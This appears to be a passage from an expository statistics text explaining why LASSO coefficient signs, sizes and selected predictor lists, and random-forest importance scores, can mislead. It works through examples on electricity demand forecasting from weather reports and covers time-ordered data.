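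Accurate forecasts are not evidence that the LASSO was right to set a coefficient to zero. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman, 2025) studies data in which a few hidden factors drive both the outcome and a large number of noisy predictors. Weather reports are arguably like this, since the time of year affects both demand and the use of hundreds of words. In such data, the best linear forecast gives some weight to a great many predictors, because averaging them cancels their noise. In simulations with three hidden factors, 100 observations and up to 10,000 predictors, adding predictors improved the LASSO's forecasts but moved its coefficients further from those of the best linear forecast. The researchers also found sets of predictors that had no members in common but forecast about equally well.

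### Is the short list an illusion?

The LASSO works best as a selection method if only a few predictors matter. Economists sometimes take a short list of selected predictors as evidence of this sparsity, as Gray and colleagues did with Australian wages. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, call this an "illusion of sparsity".

"Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity" uses a model that can drop predictors, shrink their coefficients or do both, and estimates from the data how much of each to do. It applies the model to six well-known data sets, on US industrial production, economic growth across countries, the return on the US stock market, the returns of individual shares, murder rates in US states, and court rulings on the seizure of private property. Only the murder data clearly favoured a small model. For industrial production,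 the best models used about 30 of the 130 predictors, but the data didn't show which 30, because different sets fitted about equally well and no predictor was consistently excluded.

In simulated data where all 100 predictors mattered, most had small coefficients, and the LASSO set many of these to zero although the predictors were useful together. Its results could therefore give the wrong impression that the dropped predictors didn't matter. The penalty came from a theoretical formula, which usually gives a stricter penalty than a search for the lowest forecast error. On the real data, an average over many models usually forecast better than single sparse models, including several kinds of LASSO.

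Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, replied to an earlier version of the paper that the method itself favours large models. The method assumes that the non-zero coefficients follow a normal distribution, and including a predictor with a coefficient near zero is then almost the same as leaving it out. They added two columns of random numbers to five of the data sets. The model included these columns less than 4% of the time with the murder data, but with the stock market data it included one of them 71% of the time and the other 48%. When Fava and Lopes changed the assumption to allow more very large coefficients, the number of predictors that appeared in the model more than half the time fell to seven of 130 for industrial production, and from 106 to 30 of 138 for the court rulings.

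The random columns are weaker evidence than they look. The stock market data cover only 68 years, and Giannone and colleagues had already found that these data provide little information about the size of the model. The method gives each predictor an even chance of inclusion at the start, so a figure near 50% mostly means that the data were uninformative. The change for industrial production is more serious, because that series has 659 months of data and the result still depended heavily on an assumption about the coefficients. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) also finds that the apparent sparsity of economic data depends strongly on such assumptions.

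Research on asset prices is similarly divided. *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) finds that the data strongly support models with many risk factors and that forcing the model to be sparse makes it worse. In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026), models with many factors do better when the set of candidates is smaller, but a sparse model does slightly better with the largest set, earning 3.59 units of return per unit of risk compared with 3.53.

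Fava and Lopes agree with Giannone and colleagues that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence, and a short list of predictors from a LASSO is not evidence of sparsity.

### The elastic net and the adaptive LASSO

The elastic net adds the squares of the coefficients to the penalty:

$$\lambda\Big[\alpha\sum_j|\beta_j| + (1-\alpha)\sum_j\beta_j^2\Big]$$

The elastic net is the LASSO at $\alpha = 1$ and ridge regression at $\alpha = 0$. Its squared term breaks the tie between duplicate columns. The squares of two coefficients of 0.2 sum to 0.08, while those of 0.4 and 0 sum to 0.16, so the elastic net splits the coefficient equally. The squared term also makes the choice between near-duplicates less abrupt. In the "snow" and "freezing" example, the LASSO's coefficients were 0.4 and 0. Adding half the sum of squared coefficients to the penalised mean squared error changes them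 to 0.22 and 0.08.

The elastic net's chart would at least show that both words carry information about demand. But the elastic net would also keep "bitter", because it spreads the coefficients over correlated predictors whether they are relevant or not. More accurate coefficients also don't guarantee better forecasts. Bratsberg and colleagues reran a well-known simulation with six predictors in two groups, each made up of near-copies of one hidden factor. The elastic net's coefficients were much closer to the correct ones, but the LASSO's forecasts were better.

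The adaptive LASSO is designed to drop irrelevant predictors that the ordinary LASSO can keep. Zhao and Yu traced the problem to the LASSO's shrinkage of large coefficients, which leaves some of the relevant predictors' effect for correlated but irrelevant predictors to pick up. The adaptive version first estimates all the coefficients by another method, such as least squares, and then runs a LASSO in which each predictor's penalty is divided by the size of its first estimate. Suppose the first estimates for cold, wind and "bitter" are 1, 1 and 0.02. The penalty per unit of coefficient is then 50 times as large for "bitter" as for the others. A coefficient of $b$ on "bitter" still reduces the penalty on cold and wind by $1.2b$, but it adds a penalty of $50b$, so "bitter" drops out.

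The adaptive LASSO depends on good first estimates. The French weather data have more words than days for training and validation, so least squares has no unique solution and the analyst would have to start with something else, such as ridge regression. When predictors are near-duplicates, the first estimates are erratic. *On LASSO for Predictive Regression* (Lee, Shi and Gao, 2018) shows that the adaptive LASSO can also fail to remove some irrelevant predictors that drift together over time, and that running the adaptive step a second time solves this.

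### When to trust the selection

The LASSO's list is most trustworthy when few predictors matter, their effects are large compared with the noise, and the irrelevant predictors have little correlation with the relevant ones. Zhao and Yu prove that the irrepresentable condition holds if every correlation is safely below $1/(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the number of relevant predictors. With five relevant predictors, the limit is 0.11. If all 52 words on the electricity study's shorter list were relevant, it would be about 0.01, and words that follow the seasons are much more strongly correlated than that. The condition can still hold when correlations exceed the limit, but an analyst can't check it directly without knowing which predictors are relevant.

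Refitting the model on different parts of the data, as Mullainathan and Spiess did, at least reveals unstable choices, and stability selection formalizes this. A predictor that LASSO keeps in every refit may still be irrelevant, since LASSO would keep "bitter" every time too.

LASSO's choices between unrelated groups of predictors are more reliable than its choices within a group. If the groups are uncorrelated with each other and each contains only one relevant predictor, the condition holds even when correlations within a group are high. But when those correlations are very high, LASSO may need an enormous amount of data to find the relevant predictor. It might reliably show that a forecast needs some word for cold and some word for wind, while its choice of "snow" over "freezing" could change after another year of reports.

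## What do the sign and size of a LASSO coefficient mean?

The sign of a LASSO coefficient shows which way the forecast moves when one predictor's value rises and the others stay the same. A predictor can have a positive coefficient even if its high values tend to go with low values of the outcome, and the reverse can also happen. The size of a coefficient depends on the predictor's units, the penalty, and how closely the predictor is related to the outcome.

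### Does a positive coefficient show that a word raises demand?

Obst and colleagues argue that it does. Spelled out, their argument has four steps:

1. A word's TF-IDF score is never negative.
2. Mentioning the word therefore raises its score from zero to some positive number.
3. The LASSO multiplies the score by the word's coefficient, so a word with a positive coefficient adds to the forecast.
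4. The presence of the word therefore causes a rise in demand.

The first three steps are correct if the other scores stay the same. A word's score is its frequency multiplied by a logarithm, which is at least 0.9 for every word in the study because the team removed words that occurred in more than 40% of the reports. But these steps concern only the forecast, so they don't justify the fourth step, which is about demand.

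Non-negative scores don't show that a word with a positive coefficient raises demand. A temperature can be negative in degrees Celsius but not in kelvin. Because a degree is the same size on both scales, the LASSO gives temperature the same coefficient either way and only the constant changes, so we learn nothing about demand by switching to kelvin. The same four-step argument would also work for any series. If we replaced the demand figures with random numbers and used a weak penalty, some words would still get positive coefficients, and we would conclude that those words raise the random numbers.

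The signs of the months also depend on what the model compares them with. Every British report names its month at the top. Suppose there were only three months, with average demand of 45 GW in January, 38 GW in April and 33 GW in July, and that each month's name scores 1 when it appears. These three models make identical forecasts:

| Constant | "January" | "April" | "July" | Total size of coefficients |
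|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | +7 | 0 | −5 | 12 |
| 33 | +12 | +5 | 0 | 17 |
| 45 | 0 | −7 | −12 | 19 |

These models fit equally well by least squares. A LASSO with a weak penalty gives something very close to the first model, because that model's coefficients have the smallest total absolute value. "July" then has a negative coefficient because July's demand is lower than April's. In the second model no month has a negative coefficient, although demand is the same.

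Adding a word with a positive coefficient to a report may not raise the forecast, because it also changes the other words' scores. If adjusting for length means dividing by the number of words, adding one word to a 50-word report lowers the other words' scores by about 2%. The forecast then rises only if the new word's coefficient times its logarithm is above the average for the words already there. In a January report full of words with large positive coefficients, adding a word with a small positive coefficient would slightly lower the forecast.

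### When the sign reverses

A word that goes with high demand can have a negative coefficient. Suppose that "freezing" has a correlation of 0.6 with demand, "frost" has a correlation of 0.3 with demand, and the two words have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. All three variables have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the LASSO minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\text{mean squared error} + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

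In this version, $\lambda$ is the same as the threshold for entry in the previous section.

| $\lambda$ | "Frost" | "Freezing" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.071 | 0 | 0.529 |
| 0.03 | −0.135 | 0.665 |
| 0 (least squares) | −0.235 | 0.765 |

"Frost" gets a negative coefficient because its correlation with demand is 0.3, lower than the 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 we would expect if it were related to demand only through "freezing". So on days with the same "freezing" score, more frost goes with less demand. One possible reason is that frost forms on clear, calm nights, and the sunny days that follow need less heating and lighting.

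The correlation of 0.3 means that when the "frost" score is one standard deviation above its mean, demand is on average 0.3 standard deviations above its own mean, across all "freezing" scores. The coefficient of −0.235 means that among days with the same "freezing" score, the best linear forecast falls by 0.235 standard deviations for each extra standard deviation of "frost". The two numbers are consistent because the "freezing" score averages 0.7 on days with a "frost" score of 1, so the average least-squares forecast for those days is 0.765 × 0.7 − 0.235, which is 0.3. The model therefore forecasts above-average demand on the average frosty day, despite the negative coefficient.

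At a $\lambda$ of 0.03, the coefficient of −0.135 still accurately describes how that model makes forecasts, but the penalty has moved it closer to zero than the least-squares value. For any $\lambda$ above about 0.071, the coefficient is zero, which means only that "frost" would improve the forecast too little to outweigh its penalty. Analysts with the same data could therefore report that frost goes with higher demand if they used the correlation, lower demand if they used a weak penalty, or no difference if they used a strong one.

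Reversals also happen in real data. Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*, predicted the prices of 205 cars from their specifications, after allowing for differences between makes. Bore (the diameter of the engine's cylinders) had a coefficient of 17.6 when it was the only predictor, but −3.7 in the LASSO. The LASSO also used the car's weight, width and engine size, so its coefficient for bore compares cars that are alike in those respects. Seven predictors, about half of those the LASSO kept, changed sign in this way.

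Richland, Kiiskinen and colleagues (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data*, used LASSO to predict the traits of 336,442 British people from genetic variants. For height, 6,698 variants, or 12% of those the LASSO kept, had a coefficient with the opposite sign to their own association with height. For body mass index, only 103 variants, or 0.3%, had such a reversal. Reversals can be much more common for one trait than for another in the same people, so forecasters can't assume they are rare in their own data.

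Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a relevant predictor's true coefficient has the same sign as its association with the outcome under one condition. Relevant predictors whose coefficients have the same sign must not be negatively correlated, and those whose coefficients have opposite signs must not be positively correlated. "Frost" and "freezing" violate this condition, since their least-squares coefficients have opposite signs and their correlation is 0.7. An analyst can't verify the condition without knowing the true coefficients, but can print each word's plain correlation with demand beside its coefficient and check whether the signs match.

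### Predictors that cancel noise

A predictor can have a large coefficient even when it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose that demand is 10 GW higher in January than in every other month. The word "january" appears once at the top of each January report, and once more in any report that compares the weather with January's. All year round, a tenth of reports make this comparison, and each comparison uses the word "compared" once.

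The word "compared" is equally common in every month, so it has no correlation with demand. But it improves a model that counts "january", because subtracting the count of "compared" from the count of "january" identifies exactly the reports written in January. The best coefficients are therefore +10 for "january" and −10 for "compared". On these raw counts, the LASSO also keeps "compared" unless the penalty exceeds about 35% of the level that would remove both words. By Obst and colleagues' reasoning, "compared" would lower demand by as much as "january" raises it.

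Statisticians call a predictor a suppressor if it improves a model by cancelling noise in another predictor. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe the problem in recordings of brain activity, where one sensor might pick up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and another only the heartbeat. The best model subtracts the second sensor from the first, so the second sensor gets a negative weight even though it records no brain signal. A surgeon who read the weights as a map of brain function might cut in the wrong place.

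In another of their examples, one sensor distinguishes two mental states fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83, and a second is useless by itself. The best combination has a correlation of 0.92 and gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. Both weights are positive this time, because the sign of a suppressor's weight depends on how the noise in the two sensors is related.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that permutation importance has the same problem. Under the earlier formula for a linear model, "compared" would score 18 and "january" 33, because shuffling either word makes the forecasts worse. The model does rely on both words, so these scores are correct. But an expert who expects a good model to use only words related to demand might reject this one, even though its forecasts are perfect.

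### Turning weights into patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose a way to convert a linear model's weights into what they call an activation pattern. The weights describe how to calculate the forecast from the predictors, and the pattern describes how each predictor varies with the forecast. For a model with one outcome, the pattern value of predictor $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, \hat y)}{\text{Var}(\hat y)}$$

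where $\hat y$ is the model's forecast. This is the average change in the predictor when the forecast rises by one unit. In the January example, "january" has a pattern value of 0.1 mentions per gigawatt and "compared" has a value of zero. "Frost" has a positive pattern value, even in the least-squares model where its coefficient is −0.235.

They tested the method on 100 simulated data sets, each with 64 sensors and 1,000 observations. A strong distracting signal overlapped with the signal of interest at some of the sensors. They then measured the correlation between the true map of the signal and several estimates of it:

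| Estimate | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, LASSO penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each sensor with the outcome | 0.87 |
| Patterns from any of the three models | 0.96–0.99 |
| Covariance of each sensor with the outcome | 0.96–0.99 |

The LASSO penalty shortened the list of sensors, but all three models, with or without a penalty, had large weights in an area with no signal. The plain covariances, which need no model, did as well as the patterns.

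For least squares with one outcome, Haufe and colleagues show that the patterns are proportional to the predictors' covariances with the outcome. For the LASSO, the optimality condition in the previous section gives nearly the same result. A predictor's covariance with the forecast is its covariance with the outcome minus its covariance with the residual, and the covariance with the residual never exceeds $\lambda$ in absolute value. In the "frost" example with a $\lambda$ of 0.03, the covariances with the forecast are 0.33 for "frost" and 0.57 for "freezing", compared with 0.30 and 0.60 for demand itself. A forecaster who already has the demand figures therefore learns little from a LASSO's patterns beyond what a table of covariances would show.

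Patterns also have the same limitations as covariances. They are high for anything that varies with demand, even if it adds nothing to the forecast. In the earlier example with cold, wind and the redundant word "bitter", "bitter" would have the highest pattern value. An engineer who wants to know how the model calculated a strange forecast needs the coefficients, not the pattern.

The forecasts must be accurate too, or the patterns will partly reflect the model's mistakes. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on analysing brain recordings, advises caution in interpreting patterns when a model predicts poorly. The British LASSO is not very accurate, so its patterns would need to be interpreted with some caution.

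### Forcing the signs to look right

An analyst can prevent implausible signs by restricting the coefficients. Chatterjee and colleagues developed a version of the LASSO, called uniLasso, that does this automatically. It fits a separate regression to each predictor, then combines their predictions using a LASSO that allows no negative weights. Each coefficient in the final model is therefore either zero or has the same sign as in that predictor's own regression.

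They argue that when there are many predictors, many different models forecast about equally well, so it makes sense to choose an interpretable one. The results often support them. In 50 random splits of the car data, uniLasso had about the same test error as the LASSO and chose predictors more consistently. A typical pair of uniLasso models shared over 80% of their predictors, compared with about 60% for the LASSO. For height, Richland and colleagues found that uniLasso used 38% fewer genetic variants, while $R^2$ fell only from 0.713 to 0.707.

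The restriction makes predictions worse when a suppressor is needed. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with two relevant predictors. In it, $x_2$ equals $x_1$ plus independent noise of the same variance, and the outcome is $x_1 - 0.5x_2$ plus a random error. They describe the association between $x_2$ and the outcome as positive, but with these variances it is exactly zero, so $x_2$ is a pure suppressor. The test error of uniLasso was about twice that of the LASSO, as we would expect if uniLasso left $x_2$ out. They note that the high cross-validation error would warn the analyst.

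Restricting the signs also changes what we can learn from the chart. Suppose a forecaster requires every winter word to have a positive or zero coefficient, on the theory that demand is higher in winter. This may well improve the forecasts if there are few data and the theory is right. But the signs are then no longer evidence for the theory, because no winter word could have a negative coefficient whatever the data. With uniLasso, the signs match those of the single-predictor regressions, which the analyst could have reported without fitting a LASSO.

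The restriction can also hide a conflict between theory and data. If the coefficient of "frost" is not allowed to be negative, it becomes zero, and $R^2$ for the least-squares model falls from 0.388 to 0.360. The forecasts are only slightly worse, and the chart shows no sign of the disagreement. A forecaster who wants to test the theory should fit the model with and without the restriction and report the coefficients and test error for each.

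### Changing the units

Suppose that demand falls by 1 GW for every extra degree Celsius and that temperature has a standard deviation of 6 degrees. In Fahrenheit the least-squares coefficient is −0.56 instead of −1, because a Fahrenheit degree is smaller, but the forecasts are the same. With the LASSO, the forecasts change too, because the penalty applies to the coefficient in whatever units the analyst uses. When temperature is the only predictor, the LASSO moves its coefficient toward zero by $\lambda/\text{Var}(x)$. These are the results for a $\lambda$ of 9:

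| Unit of temperature | Least-squares coefficient | LASSO coefficient | LASSO effect in GW per °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | −1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1 °F | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.86 |
| 10 °C | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Measuring temperature in tens of degrees instead of degrees makes its coefficient, and therefore the penalty on it, ten times as large, so the LASSO can drop temperature altogether. If temperature were the only predictor, the analyst could compensate by choosing a new $\lambda$. But when there are several predictors, the same $\lambda$ applies to all of them, so a predictor measured in large units is at a disadvantage whatever the value of $\lambda$.

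The scale of a word's TF-IDF score depends on how common the word is. Under the same assumptions as before, a 50-word British report that contains "january" and "sunday" once each gives them scores of about 0.049 and 0.039. If their bars in the chart were equally long, "january" would therefore have the larger effect on the forecast, and "sunday" would need a coefficient about 27% larger to match it.

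The effect of a coefficient also depends on report length. One mention of "january" scores half as much in a 100-word report as in a 50-word one, so it adds half as much to the forecast, although January is just as cold. French reports are about twice as long as British ones, so a month's name would need a coefficient about twice as large there to have the same effect.

A single bar is also hard to interpret by itself. Obst and colleagues scaled the demand series to run from 0 to 1, so a coefficient is the change in the forecast, as a fraction of the range of demand, when a word's score rises by one. But "january" would score 1 only if it made up about 20 of the 50 words in the report. A more useful chart would show the coefficient multiplied by the word's usual score and converted to gigawatts. If the coefficient of "january" were 2 and the range of demand were 30 GW, one mention, which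 scores 0.049, would add 2 × 0.049 × 30, or about 3 GW, to the forecast.

### What standardising fixes

The usual remedy is to standardise each predictor by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A temperature predictor then gives the same forecasts in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and each coefficient is the change in the forecast when its predictor rises by one standard deviation. Obst and colleagues do not mention scaling the word scores, and scikit-learn's LASSO leaves predictors on their original scale unless the analyst rescales them.

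Standardising the columns makes little difference to the comparison between "january" and "sunday". If all the reports had 50 words, the standard deviations of the two columns would be within about 1% of each other, because "january" scores higher when it appears but appears less often. Two words with equal effects would then have coefficients about 26% apart after standardising, instead of 27% without it.

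Standardising makes more difference to rare words. For example, a word might appear in only eight of the 2,922 British training reports. If the words are uncorrelated and not standardised, the LASSO would keep that word only if one mention changed demand by about 12 times as much as a mention of "january". After standardising, one mention would still need about five times the effect.

Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, work out how this bias against rare predictors depends on the scaling. Suppose a yes-or-no predictor is "yes" on a fraction $q$ of days and raises the outcome by $\beta$. If the predictors are uncorrelated and there is no noise, their result for the LASSO is equivalent to

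$$\hat\beta = \beta - \lambda\frac{s}{q(1-q)}$$

where $s$ is the number by which the analyst divided the predictor, and $\hat\beta$ is the coefficient after converting it back to the original units. If the right-hand side is negative, the coefficient is zero. The table shows the coefficients when the true effect is always 6 GW. For each kind of scaling, $\lambda$ is set so that a predictor that is "yes" on half of days loses 1 GW.

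| Share of "yes" days | No scaling | Divided by standard deviation | Divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 7 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 12 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Standardising reduces the bias against rare predictors, and dividing by the variance removes it. But real data contain noise, and a coefficient for something that happened on only a few days mostly reflects whatever else happened on those days. Larsson and Wallin show that the LASSO's estimates for very rare predictors become extremely erratic after dividing by the variance. The chance that the LASSO keeps such a predictor also approaches 100%, even if the predictor is useless. A forecaster who used this scaling for weather reports could fill the chart with words that happened to appear on a few unusual days.

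The choice of scaling can change which predictors have nonzero coefficients. On four real data sets, Larsson and Wallin compared standardising with dividing each predictor by its largest absolute value, and chose the penalty by cross-validation each time. For a data set on chemicals called triazines, the five predictors with the largest coefficients after standardising all had coefficients of zero under the other scaling. Readers of a coefficient chart therefore need to know how the analyst scaled the predictors, and whether the chart shows the coefficients before or after converting them back to the original units.

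### How the penalty distorts size

Even when the predictors are on a common scale, the LASSO's coefficients are usually too small. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the penalty shrinks each coefficient by the same amount, so small coefficients lose a larger share of their size than large ones.

This affects the team's comparison of weekend days. "Saturday" and "sunday" occur equally often and have nearly the same scores, so their units are comparable. Suppose that demand is 4 GW lower on Saturdays and 6 GW lower on Sundays, and that the penalty reduces both effects by 2 GW. The chart would then show 2 and 4 GW. The order and the 2 GW difference would be right, but Sunday's effect would look twice as large as Saturday's instead of one and a half times as large. Obst and colleagues are justified in saying that the model lowers its forecast more on Sundays, but the ratio of the two bars exaggerates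 the relative size of the Sunday effect.

When predictors are correlated, the penalty can make some coefficients larger. The redundant word "bitter" had a coefficient of zero under least squares and 0.50 at a threshold of 0.7, because it was a proxy for cold and wind. A word's coefficient can therefore include part of the effect of other words whose coefficients the penalty has reduced.

Some analysts use the LASSO only to select predictors, and then estimate their coefficients again by least squares. This removes the shrinkage but can make the coefficients too large, because a predictor is more likely to be selected if chance has exaggerated its relationship with the outcome. Using separate data for the second step avoids this problem but leaves fewer observations for each step. Refitting doesn't change what the coefficients mean, and a refitted model with both "frost" and "freezing" would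 still give "frost" a coefficient of −0.235.

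## What changes when the observations are ordered in time?

Most of the results above assume that observations are independent, but electricity demand and temperature are usually close to their values the day before. This dependence makes out-of-bag errors smaller than real forecast errors and can give high importance to predictors that only identify a time period. It also leads the LASSO to find relationships between unrelated series.

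### Why out-of-bag days are too easy to forecast

A standard resample leaves out about 37% of the days, but these days are scattered over the whole period. If a tree's resample leaves out 14 January, the chance that it also leaves out both 13 and 15 January is about 0.37², or 14%. For the other 86% of left-out days, the tree has trained on the day before, the day after or both, which it cannot do when forecasting next winter.

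Suppose an analyst adds a column that numbers the days in order, and the other predictors leave part of demand unexplained. This part drifts up and down with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive days. A deep tree can use the day number to put a left-out day in the same final group as its neighbour. If it forecasts the neighbour's value, its mean squared error is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, compared with 1 for a constant forecast. Shuffling the day numbers makes the tree forecast each left-out day with the value of an unrelated day, which raises the error to about 2. The column's permutation importance is therefore about 1.8, close to the 2 that a perfect predictor of the drift would have.

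In the following year, every day number is higher than any in the training data, so the tree puts all the new days in the same final group and gives them the same forecast. Shuffling the day numbers therefore makes no difference, and the column's importance for these forecasts is exactly zero.

Few analysts would rely on a day counter by accident, but other predictors can also indicate when a day occurred. A weather service might employ a writer for a single winter who often uses the word "raw". If demand was unusually high that winter for some other reason, "raw" would help to forecast left-out days from that winter but not days from other years. Obst and colleagues tested their forecasts on later years, so this problem doesn't affect their published errors. But they selected their 52 words using only the years on which they grew the forest, so it could have affected which words they chose.

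### Drug sales in Greece

Schisa and Farnè (2025), in *The Impact of Climatic Factors on Respiratory Pharmaceutical Demand*, forecast weekly sales of prescription drugs for respiratory illness in Greece. They trained their models on the first 338 of 390 weeks and tested them on the last 52. To allow for autocorrelation, they grew each of their forest's 1,000 trees on seven randomly chosen blocks of 52 consecutive weeks.

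Even so, the out-of-bag results were too optimistic. The forest's typical error was 24,460 on out-of-bag weeks and 33,362 on the final year, or 36% higher. $R^2$ fell less sharply, from 0.64 to 0.55, because sales in the final year were further from their earlier average. Schisa and Farnè explain that the left-out weeks were close in time to the blocks used for training and often shared their seasonal patterns. A tree could also learn from weeks on both sides of a gap. For example, sales fell during the pandemic, and a tree trained without one pandemic week had usually been trained on others.

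The forest's most important predictor, ranked above the previous week's sales, came from another forecasting model. Schisa and Farnè used Prophet, an open-source tool, to fit a curve with a trend and a repeating yearly pattern to past sales, then gave the forest the curve's values. But Prophet had fitted the curve to all the training weeks, including the out-of-bag weeks that a particular tree left out, so those weeks weren't entirely new to that tree.

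The ranking used impurity importance, which is also calculated from the training weeks. The ranking shows that the forest relied heavily on a smooth summary of past sales. We can infer from this that sales had a trend and a seasonal pattern, but not what produced them.

### Resampling blocks

Goehry, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Random Forests for Time Series*, describe the method that the Greek study used, called the moving block bootstrap:

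1. The analyst chooses a block length, such as 24 hours or seven days.
2. The computer picks a starting point at random and takes that many consecutive observations.
3. It repeats this step until the resample is large enough.
4. It grows a tree on the resample in the usual way.

The tree still ignores the order of the observations, so blocks only affect which observations it sees. If we cut a long daily series into fixed 30-day blocks and resample whole blocks, only about 4% of left-out days have an adjacent day in the resample, compared with 86% for ordinary resampling.

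Moving blocks undersample the two ends of the series. In the Greek data, the last training week belongs to only one of the 287 possible blocks, so about 98% of the trees are trained without it. A week in the middle is missing from only about 25% of the trees. The weeks closest to the forecast period therefore have the least influence on the forest. A circular version corrects this by joining the end of the series to the beginning.

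Goehry and colleagues tested blocks on the hourly electricity use of a college laboratory building. They trained forests on January to October 2015, chose the block length using November, and made 24-hour-ahead forecasts for December. Blocks reduced the typical error by up to 11%, and the best length was around 24 hours. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the training hours before forming the blocks, which suggests that it came from the order of the data.

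Block resampling has had mixed results elsewhere. On series from two forecasting competitions, moving blocks beat ordinary resampling for 57–59% of the series in one and 49–52% in the other. In *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) forecast French demand during the 2022–2023 energy crisis and found that block resampling reduced their forest's typical error from 2.5 to 2.2 GW. Once they added mobile phone data on where people were, the error was 2.0 GW with or without blocks.

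Goehry and colleagues recommend a block as long as the shortest seasonal cycle, or two to three times as long. This rule is meant for accurate forecasts and may not give a fair out-of-bag test. With 24-hour blocks, the resample can still include the days before and after a left-out day. Year-long blocks are safer, but in a short series they leave few distinct resamples, so the trees become too similar.

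Many forecasters still draw single observations instead of blocks. Attolico did so for the Singapore nowcasts to save computing time and left blocks for future research, although drawing blocks takes no longer. Masini and colleagues routinely use blocks, but note that the theory of random forests covered only independent observations. *Random forests for time-dependent processes* (Goehry, 2020) extended part of that theory to stable series in which the dependence between observations weakens as they get further apart in time. It proved that the forecasts approach the best possible ones as the data grow, but not that the importance scores are right.

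### Shuffling blocks

Goehry and colleagues also propose shuffling blocks when measuring importance, so that a week of temperatures, for example, moves together. For each tree, they find the unbroken runs of out-of-bag observations. They keep runs of exactly the block length, cut somewhat longer ones to that length, and discard shorter ones. They then shuffle one predictor's blocks among these runs and measure the rise in error.

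Shuffling fixed blocks can completely hide a variable's importance. In the laboratory data, each fixed 24-hour block started at the same hour, so swapping blocks left the hour of the day unchanged. Its importance was therefore zero, although the building's electricity use follows a clear daily pattern. Fixed seven-day blocks would likewise give the day of the week an importance of zero. Goehry and colleagues advise against fixed blocks for this purpose. With moving blocks, the importance scores were much like those from ordinary shuffling.

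The method also needs plenty of data. With blocks of 52 weeks, most trees in the Greek forest would not have two left-out years to swap. And shuffling blocks does not prevent extrapolation, since a week of January temperatures can still end up in August.

### Measuring importance on a later period

A more direct remedy is to fit the model to data up to some date, shuffle each predictor in the data after that date, and measure how much worse the forecasts get. *Learning about Spatial and Temporal Proximity using Tree-Based Methods* (2024) points out that this works for any model, because it needs no out-of-bag observations, and that averaging over several shuffles makes the scores more stable.

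Goulet Coulombe (2019), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, uses both kinds of score to study forecasts of the US economy. Each final group in the forest contains a small regression instead of an average. The out-of-bag score measures which predictors helped throughout the sample, while the later-period score measures which ones helped in a forecasting test from mid-2007 to the end of 2014. Goulet Coulombe treats these as different concepts, both of interest, and uses both to shortlist predictors.

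Goulet Coulombe considers out-of-bag scores acceptable for forecasts one period ahead if the model includes enough past values of the outcome. The errors then have little autocorrelation left for a period marker to pick up. For longer horizons, Goulet Coulombe warns that the scores may be distorted and suggests using blocks. The study takes a similar precaution when estimating how the model's coefficients changed over time. For each quarter, it averages only the trees trained without data from the four quarters on either side.

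The date itself was one of the predictors that stood out for inflation. Goulet Coulombe takes this as a sign that inflation's behaviour has changed over the decades, which is plausible. But a forest can't use the date to predict the next change. When Goulet Coulombe fitted a model to data up to 1995 and projected how inflation would respond to unemployment afterwards, the projection was far off.

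A later-period score depends heavily on what happened in that period. The years 2007 to 2014 included one severe recession, so a predictor could rank high because it signalled that one event. Forecasters can reduce this problem by moving the cut-off forward a year at a time. They fit the model on data up to 2010 and score it on 2011, then fit it on data up to 2011 and score it on 2012, and so on. They should report the score for each year as well as the average, because a predictor that helped every year is more convincing than one that helped a lot in a single year.

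### Unrelated series that move together

For the LASSO, the main danger is that two independent series can be highly correlated by chance. If each series wanders slowly, 100 observations may contain only a few long swings, and these can easily line up.

Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli (2024), in *ARMAr-LASSO*, relate this to an old correction for sample size. Suppose each series equals a fraction $\phi$ of its previous value plus a new random shock. For a correlation between two such series, $T$ observations are worth only about

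$$T \times \frac{1-\phi_1\phi_2}{1+\phi_1\phi_2}$$

independent ones. The table applies this to 100 observations of two independent series with the same $\phi$. The last column is approximately one divided by the square root of the effective number.

| $\phi$ | Effective number of observations | Standard deviation of the chance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 47 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.31 |
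| 0.95 | 5 | 0.44 |

With a $\phi$ of 0.9, a correlation of 0.6 between unrelated series is only about two standard deviations from zero. An analyst with 50 such irrelevant predictors should expect two or three to be at least that strongly correlated with the outcome. This requires both series to be persistent, because the formula gives the full 100 observations if either $\phi$ is zero.

Chance correlations among the predictors are a further problem because they can violate the irrepresentable condition in the sample even if it holds in the population. When Tonini and colleagues simulated ten independent series, the largest correlation between any two of them rose with $\phi$. It was about as large with 250 observations and $\phi = 0.9$ as with 50 observations and $\phi = 0.3$.

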